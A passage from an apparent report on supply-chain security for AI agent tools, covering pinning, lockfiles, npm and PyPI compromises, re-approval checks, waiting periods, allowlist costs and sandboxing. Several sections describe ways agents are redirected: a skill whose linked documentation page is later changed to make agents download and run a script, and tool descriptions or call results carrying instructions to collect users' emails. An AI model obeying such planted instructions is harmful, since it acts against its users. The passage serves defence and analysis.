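| What changes | Does the pin help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases version 1.4.3 | Yes | Agents keep loading 1.4.2 until somebody moves the pin |
| Another package that the connector needs | Only if the pin covers that package too | The installer may choose new versions of everything underneath 1.4.2 |
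| A web page that the connector tells the agent to read | No | The approved file still contains the same address, and only the page is different |
| The code behind a remote connector | No | The company has no copy of the code to pin |

Changes in a tool's dependencies are easy to overlook. A small program may need sixty other packages, and its publisher often accepts a range of versions for each so that bug fixes are installed automatically. Two installations of version 1.4.2 of the program a week apart can therefore contain different code. A lockfile prevents this by listing the exact version and hash of every dependency, but only if the installer uses it.

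The publisher could copy an outside page into the package, where the pin would cover it. The client can at least record a remote server's descriptions of its functions and detect when they change.

### chalk, debug and Shai-Hulud

In September 2025, an attacker used a fake support email to take over the npm account of the maintainer of chalk and debug, two small packages that colour text and print diagnostic messages. The attacker published malicious versions of these and 16 other packages, aimed at stealing cryptocurrency. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that the official MCP development kit for JavaScript and TypeScript relied indirectly on the compromised packages. It also reports that, in a quick scan, a significant percentage of the MCP servers on npm were at risk. Stacklok sells software for running MCP servers, but anyone can check which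 packages the kit depends on.

A company with an allowlist of MCP servers would probably never have heard of chalk. It would have approved a connector that used the development kit, and the kit brought in chalk and other packages.

A worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm later that month. It stole publishing keys from developers' computers and used them to release infected versions of the developers' own packages. Those developers' good reputations helped the worm infect other developers, and it spread to hundreds of packages.

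### LiteLLM, axios and ChainDrop

The first of three large compromises in 2026 hit LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to many language models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its release process. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions. LiteLLM reports that these were available for about 40 minutes, but the upload and quarantine times in NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) are almost three hours apart. PyPI's figure is 2 hours and 32 minutes.

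A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. According to Integrity360 (2026), the second version kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch, which reported the malware to PyPI. The attackers flooded the public discussion with automated comments and used a maintainer's stolen account to close it.

A week later, attackers compromised axios, which JavaScript programs use to make web requests. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account. The attackers had posed as a company's founder, invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting, where he installed what he took to be a missing component. The software gave them control of his computer and his npm login. People noticed the first malicious release about 40 minutes after it appeared and reported it on GitHub, but the attacker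 used the maintainer's account to delete their reports. Another axios developer then contacted npm directly.

Muncaster describes the largest of the three in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). On 4 August, attackers took over the GitHub account of the developer of keyv, a storage library, and released a worm based on Shai-Hulud. The worm had compromised 444 packages within four hours, according to Everywan's *ChainDrop* (2026).

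| | LiteLLM | axios | ChainDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route in | A security scanner in the release process | The maintainer's computer | The maintainer's GitHub account |
| Time available | 40 minutes to 3 hours, depending on the account | 2 hours 54 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes for the whole outbreak |
| Reach | More than 119,000 malicious downloads | A package with over 100 million downloads a week | Packages with 2 billion installs a month |
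| Discovery | A crash on a user's computer | Outside detections and users' reports | Security companies' analysis of new releases |

The figures for reach aren't comparable. Only LiteLLM's figure counts downloads of malicious versions. The other two count all downloads of the affected packages, nearly all of them harmless. For ChainDrop, Unit 42 found 453 public code repositories that matched the worm's method of sending out stolen data, and saw the worm run in ten separate environments. Those are minimum figures from one company, but they suggest that a package's download count can be very different from the number of victims.

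An allowlist of package names would have admitted the malicious releases of axios, litellm and keyv. An entry for "axios", for example, matches the malicious version 1.14.1 as well as the harmless 1.14.0. Adding the publisher to the entry wouldn't have helped with axios or keyv, because their malicious releases came through the publishers' real accounts. An allowlist of exact versions would have blocked all of them.

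An allowlist that covered every dependency by name might also have stopped the axios attack. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares the malicious release with the previous one and finds all 85 source files identical. The attacker had changed only the package's description file, adding a dependency called plain-crypto-js that contained the malware. Such a list would have had no entry for plain-crypto-js. But the allowlists in Claude Code and Copilot check which MCP server a user starts, not the packages installed with it.

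Compromises of well-known packages matter because those packages have the most users. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports on an analysis by Databricks, a data company, of about 5,400 malicious npm packages from December 2025 to October 2026. Compromised legitimate packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the download exposure. The exposure figure uses monthly download snapshots, which seem to include harmless versions, so it may overstate the compromised packages' share of malicious downloads. If their share of exposure were exactly 99%, each were malicious for three hours of the month, and the attackers' own packages were available all month, the compromised packages would account for only about 30% of malicious downloads. That would still be well above their 7% share of the packages, and an allowlist that checks only names would admit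 every compromised package it had already approved.

### The page outside the skill

AIR changed what its test skill, brand-landingpage, made agents do without releasing a new version. The skill's instructions told the agent to set up a Google design tool by following the documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. The Hacker News reports that the address at first led to Google's real documentation, and that all the scanners AIR tried, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and those that skills.sh uses, passed the skill. After many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page so that agents would download and run a script. A criminal's script could have done anything the agent could do.

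Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the story against the public record. The file was still on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR published its experiment, and he found no malicious line in it. Its instructions to trust the current documentation and to handle installation without bothering the user are what an honest author might write for new software. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know the real one to notice.

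AIR is the only source for its figure of 26,000 agents, but the method doesn't depend on that number. A pin on the skill would still have matched, and rescanning the same files would have found nothing new.

Reviewers can refuse any skill that makes agents follow instructions from a page that somebody can edit. Anthropic already has a similar rule for connectors in its directory. Applying such a rule to skills would exclude many legitimate ones, though, because linking to current documentation is good practice, and a copy inside the package soon goes out of date. A narrower rule might allow skills to link to pages for reference but require anything the agent installs to have a fixed version and hash.

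### A pin that four agents didn't check

Pinning also fails if the agent doesn't check what it has installed. Plugin marketplaces pin a plugin to a commit, a saved version of its code identified by a hash. In September 2026 AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the pin would still appear to be in force. Where plugins updated automatically, the different code could be installed without any action by the user.

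The missing step was comparing the hash of the installed code with the pinned hash. Only the agent can do this reliably, because it installs the code. Even a marketplace that reviewed every plugin perfectly could not guarantee which code its users ran.

Of the four agents that AIR named, Claude Code has had a fix since version 2.1.179 and Codex since 0.146.0. As of 21 September 2026, Copilot had none, and Gemini CLI won't get one because Google has discontinued it. AIR says the flaw didn't affect customers of its own marketplace and filter. The two fixes are better evidence that the problem was real than AIR's mention of "millions of agents", which refers to agents that had the flaw, not agents that were attacked.

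Red Hat (2026) warns that anyone who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plugin gets whatever is in the repository at that moment. One installation can also cover a long chain in which a skill runs a command, the command calls a script and the script contacts an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to the installation and not to each step.

### Fifteen sets of dependencies under one version number

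*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a failure that Corelight, which sells network-monitoring products, found on an administrator's computer in its own lab. One MCP server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, although its settings named a fixed release and nobody had changed them. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the MCP development kit and a package that handles encryption.

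The launcher, uvx, caused the changes. It ignored the project's lockfile and resolved the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Most starts reused an earlier build. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, and over time the launcher had stored 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

If a malicious dependency is available for three hours, a computer that rebuilds every 48 hours at random times has about a one in 16 chance of installing it. A company with 200 such computers could expect 12 or 13 infections. Each stored build might keep running the malware after the registry had removed it. The servers on Corelight's machine could reach the firewall and ten other management systems, so a single infection could be serious.

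The changes seem to have been ordinary updates, and one computer isn't enough to tell how common the problem is. Corelight therefore reviewed the recommended installation of 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. Installed as recommended, 23 of them would fetch dependencies from a public registry at each start, installation or build. James Lagermann, who ran the tests, said every administrator he had talked to used at least one such server, but he didn't say how many administrators that was.

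### Lockfiles

Lockfiles worked when people used them. Corelight installed five servers once from lockfiles and turned off update checks. It then started them 457 times over two weeks, and each time the packages matched the original list. SANS (2026), which trains security staff, reports that organisations whose lockfiles kept axios at an earlier version avoided the malicious release, as did those that blocked installation scripts. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected, because its dependencies had fixed versions.

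The main objection is that locked code gets old. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have chosen that day, including some that mattered for security. Lagermann runs a nightly check for known vulnerabilities on the servers he maintains and updates them the next morning if it finds one. A company can do that for a dozen tools, but a single user probably won't.

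A lockfile also preserves whatever package versions it recorded when it was made, even malicious ones. If a developer had regenerated hers during the three hours when axios was malicious, the file would have recorded the malicious version with a correct hash, and every colleague who used it would have installed the malware. Inspecting the installed folder later might not have revealed the problem, because the malware left behind a clean-looking copy of plain-crypto-js (UNU, 2026). The lockfile would have been better evidence, since it would have listed a package that nobody had asked for.

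So lockfiles turn a stream of unnoticed changes into occasional deliberate ones. Somebody still has to decide whether to accept each new set.

### Asking again after a change

Moving a tool's pin to a new version means approving the tool a second time. Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, recommends reviewing the package again before doing so, as Docker does for the servers in its catalogue. Reading the changes between two versions usually takes much less time than reading the whole tool, and it would have revealed the extra address in postmark-mcp.

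A client can't compare a remote server's code, but comparing the server's function descriptions is a partial substitute. When the user approves the server, the client saves a hash of every function's name, description and expected inputs. If the hash changes, the client stops and asks the user to approve the server again. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *MCP Supply Chain Security* promotes the consultancy's own program, mcp-warden, which does this during software testing.

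A hash check on the description would catch a calendar connector whose description changed to tell the model to collect the user's emails. It wouldn't catch a connector that kept its description and began copying appointments to someone else, because the copying happens on the publisher's computer. A malicious server could also put its instructions in the results of a call, which the model reads too. Those results differ every time, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

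The other difficulty is that honest servers change too. Dubey (2026), who runs a web agency that depends on MCP servers for publishing, customer support and sales records, lists six incidents in *MCP Servers Change Under You*. They include tools that disappeared and servers that returned wrong results, and he presents none of them as an attack. Suppose a company uses 12 remote servers and each changes a description once a month. One administrator can review 12 changes a month. But if the client prompts each of 100 employees separately, they will see 1,200 prompts a month, nearly all about harmless edits, and will soon get used to clicking "yes".

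A client could require a new approval only for the changes most likely to matter. In the Databricks data, attackers had added or altered an installation script in 78% of the compromised versions, so a new script is a good reason to stop an update. Stopping updates that add a dependency would have caught the axios compromise, but it would also have stopped the FastAPI release that Amazon's scanner wrongly called malware because of a new dependency. Checking for a change of owner would miss most of the compromises, because they used a legitimate account and left the ownership records unchanged.

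### Signed releases

The axios attacker published directly to npm with the maintainer's login. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, noticed that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub and suggests treating such a mismatch as a warning sign. Axios's developers had been considering "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts releases only from the project's automated build system, so a stolen npm password would not have been enough to publish the malicious versions. The build system can also sign a record of which source code it used.

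But the attacker controlled the maintainer's whole computer, and might have been able to change the source code on GitHub and let the build system build and sign the release. The ChainDrop attackers did this with keyv, so their releases carried valid signatures. A valid signature shows that the code came through the project's usual route, but not that the maintainer wanted it there.

Signatures are still worth requiring. They rule out the simplest kind of theft and link each release to source code that a reviewer can compare with the previous version, though they don't replace that comparison.

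### Waiting a week

A waiting period requires less of the user than any of this. A week is about 45 times as long as the whole ChainDrop outbreak and more than 50 times as long as the axios release was available. Waiting even one day would have been enough to avoid all three compromises and most of the releases that Santos-Grueiro studied.

Waiting a week before accepting a new release does much less against malware that nobody notices. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023, in a three-year campaign that a week's wait would have done little to stop. The attackers had created these packages themselves rather than taking over popular ones, so a review or a reputation score would have had a better chance of keeping them out. A wait also doesn't help with AIR's outside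 page, because there was no new release to delay, or with a remote server, because everyone gets its new code at the same moment.

**Security fixes.** The reference MCP server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, has a setting meant to keep the agent inside one project. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) reports that this restriction could fail in every version before the one released on 28 October 2026. A company that waits seven days before installing every update would have installed the fix on 4 November, while one that had pinned an older version and forgotten about it would still be exposed.

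Let *m* be the chance that a release is malicious and that somebody discovers this during the wait. Let *s* be the chance that, in the same period, an attacker exploits a hole that the release would have closed. If both would do equal damage, waiting makes sense when *m* is greater than *s*. For most releases *s* is close to zero because they close no serious hole, and waiting only delays new features. For an urgent fix *s* may be far larger than *m*, particularly because attackers can study the fix to find the hole.

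This supports exempting security fixes, as Dependabot does. But the exemption must not depend on the publisher's own label, because an attacker with a stolen account could label malware a security fix. An entry in an independent vulnerability database is harder, though not impossible, to fake. Someone could also review exempted releases immediately, since there should be few of them.

Waiting still depends on somebody noticing the malware, and the LiteLLM attack gives an idea of how many early users that takes. The crash at FutureSearch came 56 minutes after the release of the version that caused it. If discovery takes a fixed number of installations, and only one user in 100 installed new releases at once, the same crash would have taken about 93 hours, or nearly four days. A one-day wait would have been too short, but a seven-day wait would have worked. The seven-day wait would fail if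 fewer than about one user in 180 installed new releases at once.

Early installers would suffer about as many infections before the discovery as they did in March, but over a longer period. After the discovery, far fewer people would install the malware while PyPI was responding, because installs would be slower. Someone would still have to install each release first, but only a few early installers are needed, and they don't have to be real users. A security company can install each new release on an isolated computer with nothing worth stealing.

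Scanners can detect malware before it has harmed anyone. PkgRadar's *Flagged-first week 2026-W35* (2026) counts 216 malicious packages that the company's scanner flagged in one week, 51% of them before a public warning. PkgRadar sells the scanner, and a flag that comes before the public warning may still come after the first theft. Scanners can also miss malware they ought to recognise. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four npm releases in September carried a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented, and that npm's own malware scanning missed them but another company, Aikido, detected them. This is a reason to have several independent scanners check a release during the wait, rather than to drop the wait.

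A company with a dozen approved tools could sensibly lock all versions, wait a few days before considering an update, and read the changes before accepting it. It would give priority to fixes for known security holes. An individual user can get much of the benefit from the wait alone, provided the launcher applies it to dependencies as well as to the tool.

### Measuring whether approvals last

The most basic missing figure is how often an agent runs something other than what somebody approved. Running Corelight's test on a larger scale could supply it. A few hundred companies could record the hash of every package, skill file and function description at approval and again each day, then report how many still matched after a month. Sorting the mismatches by cause would show whether new versions, dependencies or remote servers caused the most. For skills, the companies would also have to save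 the outside pages that agents read.

pnpm's one-day default offers a chance to test the worry about waiting. For each malicious release, npm could publish when someone first detected it, whether the evidence came from a scan or from a victim, and what share of installations at the time came from software that waits. If detection by victims became slower as that share grew, while scanners failed to make up the difference, longer waits would be losing their value. If scanners found nearly all the malware within a day whatever the share, there would be little reason to worry, and little reason to wait a whole week.

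Measuring the harm from delayed fixes requires counting the MCP servers that attackers exploited through a known vulnerability after the fix was released but before a typical waiting period would have ended. A registry could compare that count with the number of malicious releases the same waiting period would have kept out.

Re-approval prompts need a trial with real users. Researchers could mix a few harmful changes, made safe for the test, into the ordinary edits to a set of remote servers and count how many of these harmful changes each user accepts. The trial should last months, because people who read the first prompt carefully may have stopped reading by the fiftieth.

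## What a closed list costs and whether people work around it

Locking versions, reading changes and reapproving tools all add to the work of keeping an allowlist. Opponents object to both this work and its results. Most of the tools an allowlist blocks are harmless, so its main day-to-day effect is to keep people from useful software or make them wait for it. Reviewers with little time will approve publishers they have heard of, so a newcomer can't win the customers who would make it well known. Whoever keeps the list can also refuse a tool for reasons unrelated to safety, such as competition with their own products. And if approval is too slow, people will load tools where the security team can't see them, which may be worse than a looser rule that everybody follows.

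### Half an hour per tool

If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing all 85,130 skills that researchers have crawled from ClawHub would take about 42,600 hours, or 24 person-years at 1,800 hours a year. A company whose staff request 60 tools a year would need 30 hours to review them.

If each of the company's 60 tools has one update a month, and reading the changes takes ten minutes, reviewing updates takes 120 hours a year, four times as long as the first reviews. By the third year the company could have 180 tools and spend 360 hours a year reviewing updates. Removing tools that nobody uses any more therefore saves more work than turning down a few requests.

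At $150,000 a year for each reviewer, reviewing every skill on ClawHub once would cost about $3.5 million. A large AI company could afford that, but a volunteer project couldn't. Keeping up with new skills would cost more. Koi counted about 10,700 skills in mid-February 2026, and Zhao and colleagues counted 66,157 on 20 April. If the two counts are comparable, ClawHub gained about 880 skills a day, and reviewing them would take about 90 full-time reviewers, not counting updates.

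Much of that effort would probably go into skills that hardly anyone uses. There is little public data on how concentrated agent tool use is. *MCP Servers Are the New Shadow IT*, from the security vendor dope.security, reports that a scan of 10,000 devices found 56 common internet domains for MCP servers. One person could review 56 services in 28 hours. But the count leaves out rare domains, and a scan for domains would miss many local servers and skills. ClawHub publishes installation counts, so one could calculate what share of installations goes to the thousand most popular skills, if nobody has manipulated the counts.

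If use is as concentrated as that scan suggests, a registry could review its most popular tools by hand and rely on scanners, blocklists and reputation scores for the rest. That would protect most users, but it wouldn't help the few firms that need a connector for an obscure accounting program. An employer can review even obscure tools, because it only has to cover what its own staff ask for.

An employer usually loses more time to the wait for approval than to the reviewer's half hour of work. If a connector would save 20 employees an hour a week each, a three-week wait loses them 60 hours, or 120 times as long as the review. A company with a long queue is probably saving money on reviewers and losing far more in employees' time, although that loss won't appear in the security team's budget.

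### How Microsoft approves servers

Microsoft says its own employees choose MCP servers from a catalogue of vetted ones. Anyone who connects to an unapproved server gets what the company calls "a friendly nudge" and instructions for registering it.

To register a server, its owner declares what it does, which data it touches, how callers log in and where it runs. Reviewers check that the server matches this declaration, that its dependencies are current and that its code contains no passwords. They then connect to it as an agent would, look for hidden instructions in its descriptions, and test whether it asks before making destructive changes. The server goes into the catalogue only after security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews. This would be hard to do in half an hour, so the 30 hours a year in the example may be much too low for a company with Microsoft's standards.

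The process is lighter for some tools. A customer support team that wanted to look up old cases picked an approved connector in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and had a first version working before lunch. Riskier servers need a named owner and the full set of reviews.

Microsoft reports that reviews have become faster and that unapproved servers are declining, but it gives no figures for either trend or for refusals. It also describes an "ideal state", not yet reached, in which it would detect an unknown server on an employee's computer, notify the likely owner and block the server until it passed an automated check. For now, some unapproved servers can evidently still run, even at a company with far more security staff than most.

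### Tools the security team doesn't know about

Vendor data suggest that unapproved AI tools are very common at work. SC Media's *Shadow AI surges as 80% of employee AI tools evade IT oversight* covers a 2026 report by Reco, an AI security company, based on data from its customers' systems. The customers had authorised 79% of their online business applications, but 80% of the AI tools, including browser extensions and MCP servers, had no oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* also cites Reco's estimate that smaller firms have 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees.

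*Shadow AI Agents* (Bowling, 2026) reports two surveys with similar results. In a survey of 200 heads of corporate security, security teams could track only 44% of the AI apps, agents and automations that employees had built. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about. The 82% includes companies that found only one such agent. An agent built by an employee also poses a different risk from a third-party tool.

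These figures don't show that allowlists drive people to evade them. If a company has no allowlist for MCP servers, an employee who installs a server isn't evading anything, but a vendor would still count it as ungoverned. The gap between business applications and AI tools may exist only because companies have had many years to approve the applications and little time to approve the tools. None of these sources compares companies that have strict lists with similar companies that have none, which would be necessary to show that lists cause evasion. Reco also has an obvious interest in reporting large numbers.

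In the earlier example, 100 employees under open admission load 1.5 malicious tools on average. If the company introduced an allowlist that contained no malware, but employees still got a third of their tools elsewhere, they would load 0.5. A blocklist that everyone's software obeyed, and that caught two thirds of malicious tools in time, would also bring the average down to 0.5, without refusing anything harmless. More generally, an allowlist stops being the safer choice once the share of tools that people load outside it exceeds the share of malicious tools that the blocklist misses.

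That comparison makes the allowlist look better than it is in one respect. If someone hides a tool from the security team, recalls won't reach it, so any malware in it may stay longer.

Some ways of bypassing a closed list are easy to prevent, and some are accidental. JFrog's *Enforce Organization-Wide MCP Policies*, written for customers of its own MCP registry, explains that a Claude Code policy holds only if developers can't edit the file of managed servers on their computers. Visual Studio Code reads its policy only at startup, so a developer who doesn't fully quit and reopen it may keep using unapproved servers without meaning to. Cursor has a separate team dashboard, so a company whose developers use all three products has to set and check its policy in three places.

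Slides from the 2026 MCP Dev Summit recommend a graded response to the unapproved servers a company finds. The security team would rank each server by number of users, risk and company policy, then block some, monitor the use of others and move those to a managed setup. This approach treats unapproved use partly as evidence of demand. If 40 people have installed the same connector, it is a good candidate for the next review.

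### Votes on unknown programs at Google

Google has much longer experience with blocking unapproved software by default on employees' computers. Suh and Saltonstall (2021) explain in *Peer reviewed 'allow' and 'deny' software installation decisions to enable scalable protection* that the company considered it nearly impossible for a central team to approve everything its workforce wanted to run. North Pole Security, which now maintains the software, describes maintaining allowlists as "not feasible at scale" in its slides on the same system.

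Google therefore let employees vote. A program called Santa blocks unknown software on Macs, and another, Upvote, handles the votes:

1. An employee tries to run an unknown program. Santa blocks it, and Upvote shows her VirusTotal's analysis and lets her vote to allow it.
2. Once enough colleagues have voted for the program, it runs, but only on the voters' computers. Anyone else who wants it has to vote too.
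3. At a second, much higher threshold, the program becomes available to everyone.
4. If any voter flags the program as malware, voting stops until an administrator has looked at it.

If the first threshold were three votes, a malicious program that fooled three people would reach three computers. Voting also avoids the forged identities Douceur described, because each vote comes from an employee the company has already identified.

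Administrators still do most of the listing in some versions of this approach. Slides from the 2024 MacSysAdmin conference show them approving about 80% of software in advance, during a monitoring period, and leaving the other 20% to votes.

Google also had to make exceptions. Suh and Saltonstall write that developers found the system especially burdensome, because every program they compile is new and therefore blocked. Administrators could approve a compiler so that the programs it produced would run on the same machine. Employees could also ask to leave strict mode, after which Santa blocked only software known to be bad. Opting out removes this burden, but then only a blocklist protects the computers of developers, who often have the most valuable access. The same exception would be worse for agent tools, because software developers are among the main users of coding agents and MCP servers.

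North Pole Security, which sells a successor to Upvote, says Google ran this approach on more than 100,000 Macs for over a decade "without breaking developer workflows". But the exceptions suggest that the strict mode did get in developers' way. Praetorian, a security firm that installed Santa and Upvote for its own staff, lists user experience among the main problems with allowlists. Neither Google nor Praetorian has published how often Santa blocked something harmless, how long people waited or how many complained. The better evidence is that Google kept most of its Macs in the strict mode, so the disruption was evidently bearable for a company with the engineers to build its own voting system.

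Peer approval would probably work less well for skills than for programs. VirusTotal's analysis helps voters judge a program, but it missed every malicious skill in the *AgentTrap* test, so voters would know little about a skill except that they wanted it.

### Registered developers on Android

An employer's list affects its own staff, but the maker of a widely used system can decide what nearly everybody may run. Google's new rules for Android show how much opposition that can cause. They require developers to verify their identity with Google and register their apps, including apps that people sideload (install from outside an app store). According to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica, verification requires a government ID and a $25 fee.

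Android's developer verification rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that Google will start extending the rules to all countries in January 2027, first through the same seven stores and then, over several months, to every other source. The rules cover certified devices, which ship with Google's services. *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites a count by F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source apps, that puts certified devices at more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

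This is an allowlist of publishers that almost anyone can join. Google verifies developers without reviewing their code. Writing for the company in *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026) says it wants to stop criminals from "hiding behind anonymity to repeatedly spread harm". He cites a Google analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. He doesn't say how many installations came from each source, so the figure doesn't show how much riskier a sideloaded app is. It also doesn't show how much of that malware comes from people an ID check would stop.

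The $25 fee alone would stop very few criminals, because the malicious connector in the earlier example earned $50 an hour and would recover the fee in half an hour. The ID requirement matters more, because a criminal can pay the fee many times but has only one passport. How well the requirement works will depend on how much it costs to buy a stolen identity or pay a stranger to register.

### Objections and concessions

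F-Droid distributes other developers' apps. In its 2025 statement, it says it can't force those developers to register with Google, and can't register the apps itself without taking exclusive rights to their identifiers. It warned that the registration rules would "end the F-Droid project" as people know it. TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* adds that F-Droid has no user accounts, so it can't count how many people would lose updates.

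The campaign Keep Android Open argues that Google is changing the terms of phones people have already bought. It says that malware authors can register while dissidents and some independent developers often can't, and that governments can more easily pressure a company that knows every developer's name. It also objects that the way around the rules runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating Android. That objection holds even if Google means well now, because developers also have to rely on its future intentions.

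The rules for disputed names favour larger developers. If several developers use the same app identifier, Android Developers' *Register on Android Developer Console* gives the right to register it to the one whose signing key accounts for more than half of all known installs. This is a sensible defence against impostors, but it also means that when two honest developers use the same identifier, the smaller one loses the right to register it.

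Google has relaxed some of its requirements. Its original timetable, in a post on the Android Developers Blog (2025), applied the September deadline to any app in the four countries, but by June 2026 Google had limited it to participating stores. Students and hobbyists can now share an app with up to 50 devices, up from 20, without a fee or government ID. It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* notes that apps which companies install on devices they manage are exempt. Apps installed from a computer through adb, a developer tool, are also exempt.

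Everyone else can use what Google calls the advanced flow. The user turns on an option in the developer settings, authenticates, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They can then allow unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely. Google wants the delay to disrupt scams in which a caller pressures the victim into installing an app at once. In a poll of Android Authority's readers, 82% called this approach overkill or said it made Android less open, though people who vote on a site about Android are more likely than most to sideload.

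Google says registered apps now account for more than 99% of Android installs, so the rules will leave most people's phones unchanged. But the figure is little evidence of how many publishers the rules will affect, since thousands of small apps could share the remaining 1%. F-Droid's prediction is also still untested. Mehta (2026), in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*, reported in September that F-Droid was about to release version 2.0, but it isn't one of the seven distributors, so the rules won't apply to it until 2027.

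The dispute matters for agents because a few companies make the most popular ones. If one of those companies allowed only tools from registered publishers, its users would gain some protection from attackers who return under new names, but developers would depend on the company to reach their customers. The objection to this dependence is much weaker when an employer restricts tools, because its staff can use other tools at home and its own data is at stake.

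### Making an allowlist cheaper

Supporters of allowlists answer that a company can keep refusing tools by default and still approve most requests quickly. North Pole Security, for example, offers a fast track in which employees approve software themselves, in "minutes, not days", once it has passed automated checks. A scanner that flags 6% of harmless tools would pass all but about four of the company's 60 requests and cut first reviews from 30 hours to two. A fast track reduces both waiting and staff time, but the list is then only as good as the scanner, which may not be very good for skills.

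Approving publishers also saves work on updates. North Pole Security says Santa can allow every app from one developer with a single rule. If 45 of the company's 60 tools came from ten familiar firms, it would need 25 reviews instead of 60, and no new entry for each release. But this favours large publishers even more, and it would have admitted the malicious version of axios.

An isolated environment lets an employee try a tool before anyone has reviewed it. She could connect the new calendar connector to a calendar of invented appointments and find out in an afternoon whether it is useful. Many requests would probably end there, which would leave the reviewer with fewer tools to check. Trials also help unknown publishers, because employees can judge a tool before the company decides whether to trust its publisher. They don't shorten the wait for anyone who needs to use the tool on real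 data.

The most promising response may be to keep different lists for different data. The same company can be the user with $50,000 to lose on one project and the hobbyist with $500 to lose on another. It could let agents that work only with public information load anything that isn't on a blocklist, and keep the allowlist for agents that can reach payroll or customers' mail. It would then refuse fewer tools for harmless work, and reviewers could spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. Each agent would have to follow one list for all its work, however, because an unreviewed tool can reach payroll data through any agent that has access to that data.

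These measures do little to limit the power of whoever keeps the list. Android's advanced flow limits it by leaving the final decision with the phone's owner. A company could also tell publishers why it refused them and let employees appeal to someone outside the security team.

A company could measure the delay its own list causes by recording every request, how long the decision took and how many people were waiting. To see whether a strict list leads people to work around it, the company could give half its teams faster approval and leave the rest in the ordinary queue, then count the unapproved tools on both groups' computers after six months. Infections would be too rare to compare within one company, so several hundred companies would have to pool their results, or each could plant harmless test tools where employees look for new ones.

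Android offers a larger test. Google could publish malware rates in the first four countries before and after the rules reach sideloaded apps, along with the share of people who turn on the advanced flow and the share of infections that come through it. The figures since September will be of little use, because the rules have so far covered only the participating stores, and most of the malware Google cites came from outside them.

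## Whether confining tools makes the choice of list matter less

Lists, scores and reviews all let some malicious tools through, take time and exclude some useful software. People who favour confinement conclude that safety should not depend on deciding which tools to admit. They would assume that any tool may be hostile and limit what it can reach, so that a mistaken approval does little damage.

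Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) makes this argument for whole agents. Anthropic divides risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do, and tries to limit the damage. Claude Code used to rely on asking users for permission, but they approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw, whereas a hard limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Willison (2026) quotes one of Anthropic's examples, in which passwords never enter the confined environment, so nothing inside it can steal them, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker.

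Confinement could therefore change which list a user needs. If it cut the careful user's possible loss from $50,000 to $500, the share of malicious tools she could accept would rise from about one in a thousand to one in eleven, the same as the hobbyist's. A blocklist might then be enough for her.

### Limits on files, processes and networks

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends running a local MCP server in a separate process with restricted permissions, or in a container that can't reach the company's internal services. It also recommends making files read-only unless the server has to change them, and using firewall rules to restrict which outside services the server can contact. Under these limits, the calendar connector could contact the calendar service but no other address, and it couldn't access the user's SSH key.

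A company can also limit what each call may do. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a call only the permissions that the agent's owner has granted and the tool has also declared. If the agent may edit the calendar but the calendar tool declares only that it reads appointments, the call can only read. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* applies a similar limit to servers that a company can't run itself, such as Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The agent program checks the server's identity and then lets the agent use only the functions that somebody has approved in advance.

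None of these limits controls which data a tool sends to a permitted address. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along permitted network paths. Information-flow control addresses this problem by labelling each document and stating which labels each destination may receive.

### An invoice reader with a hidden routine

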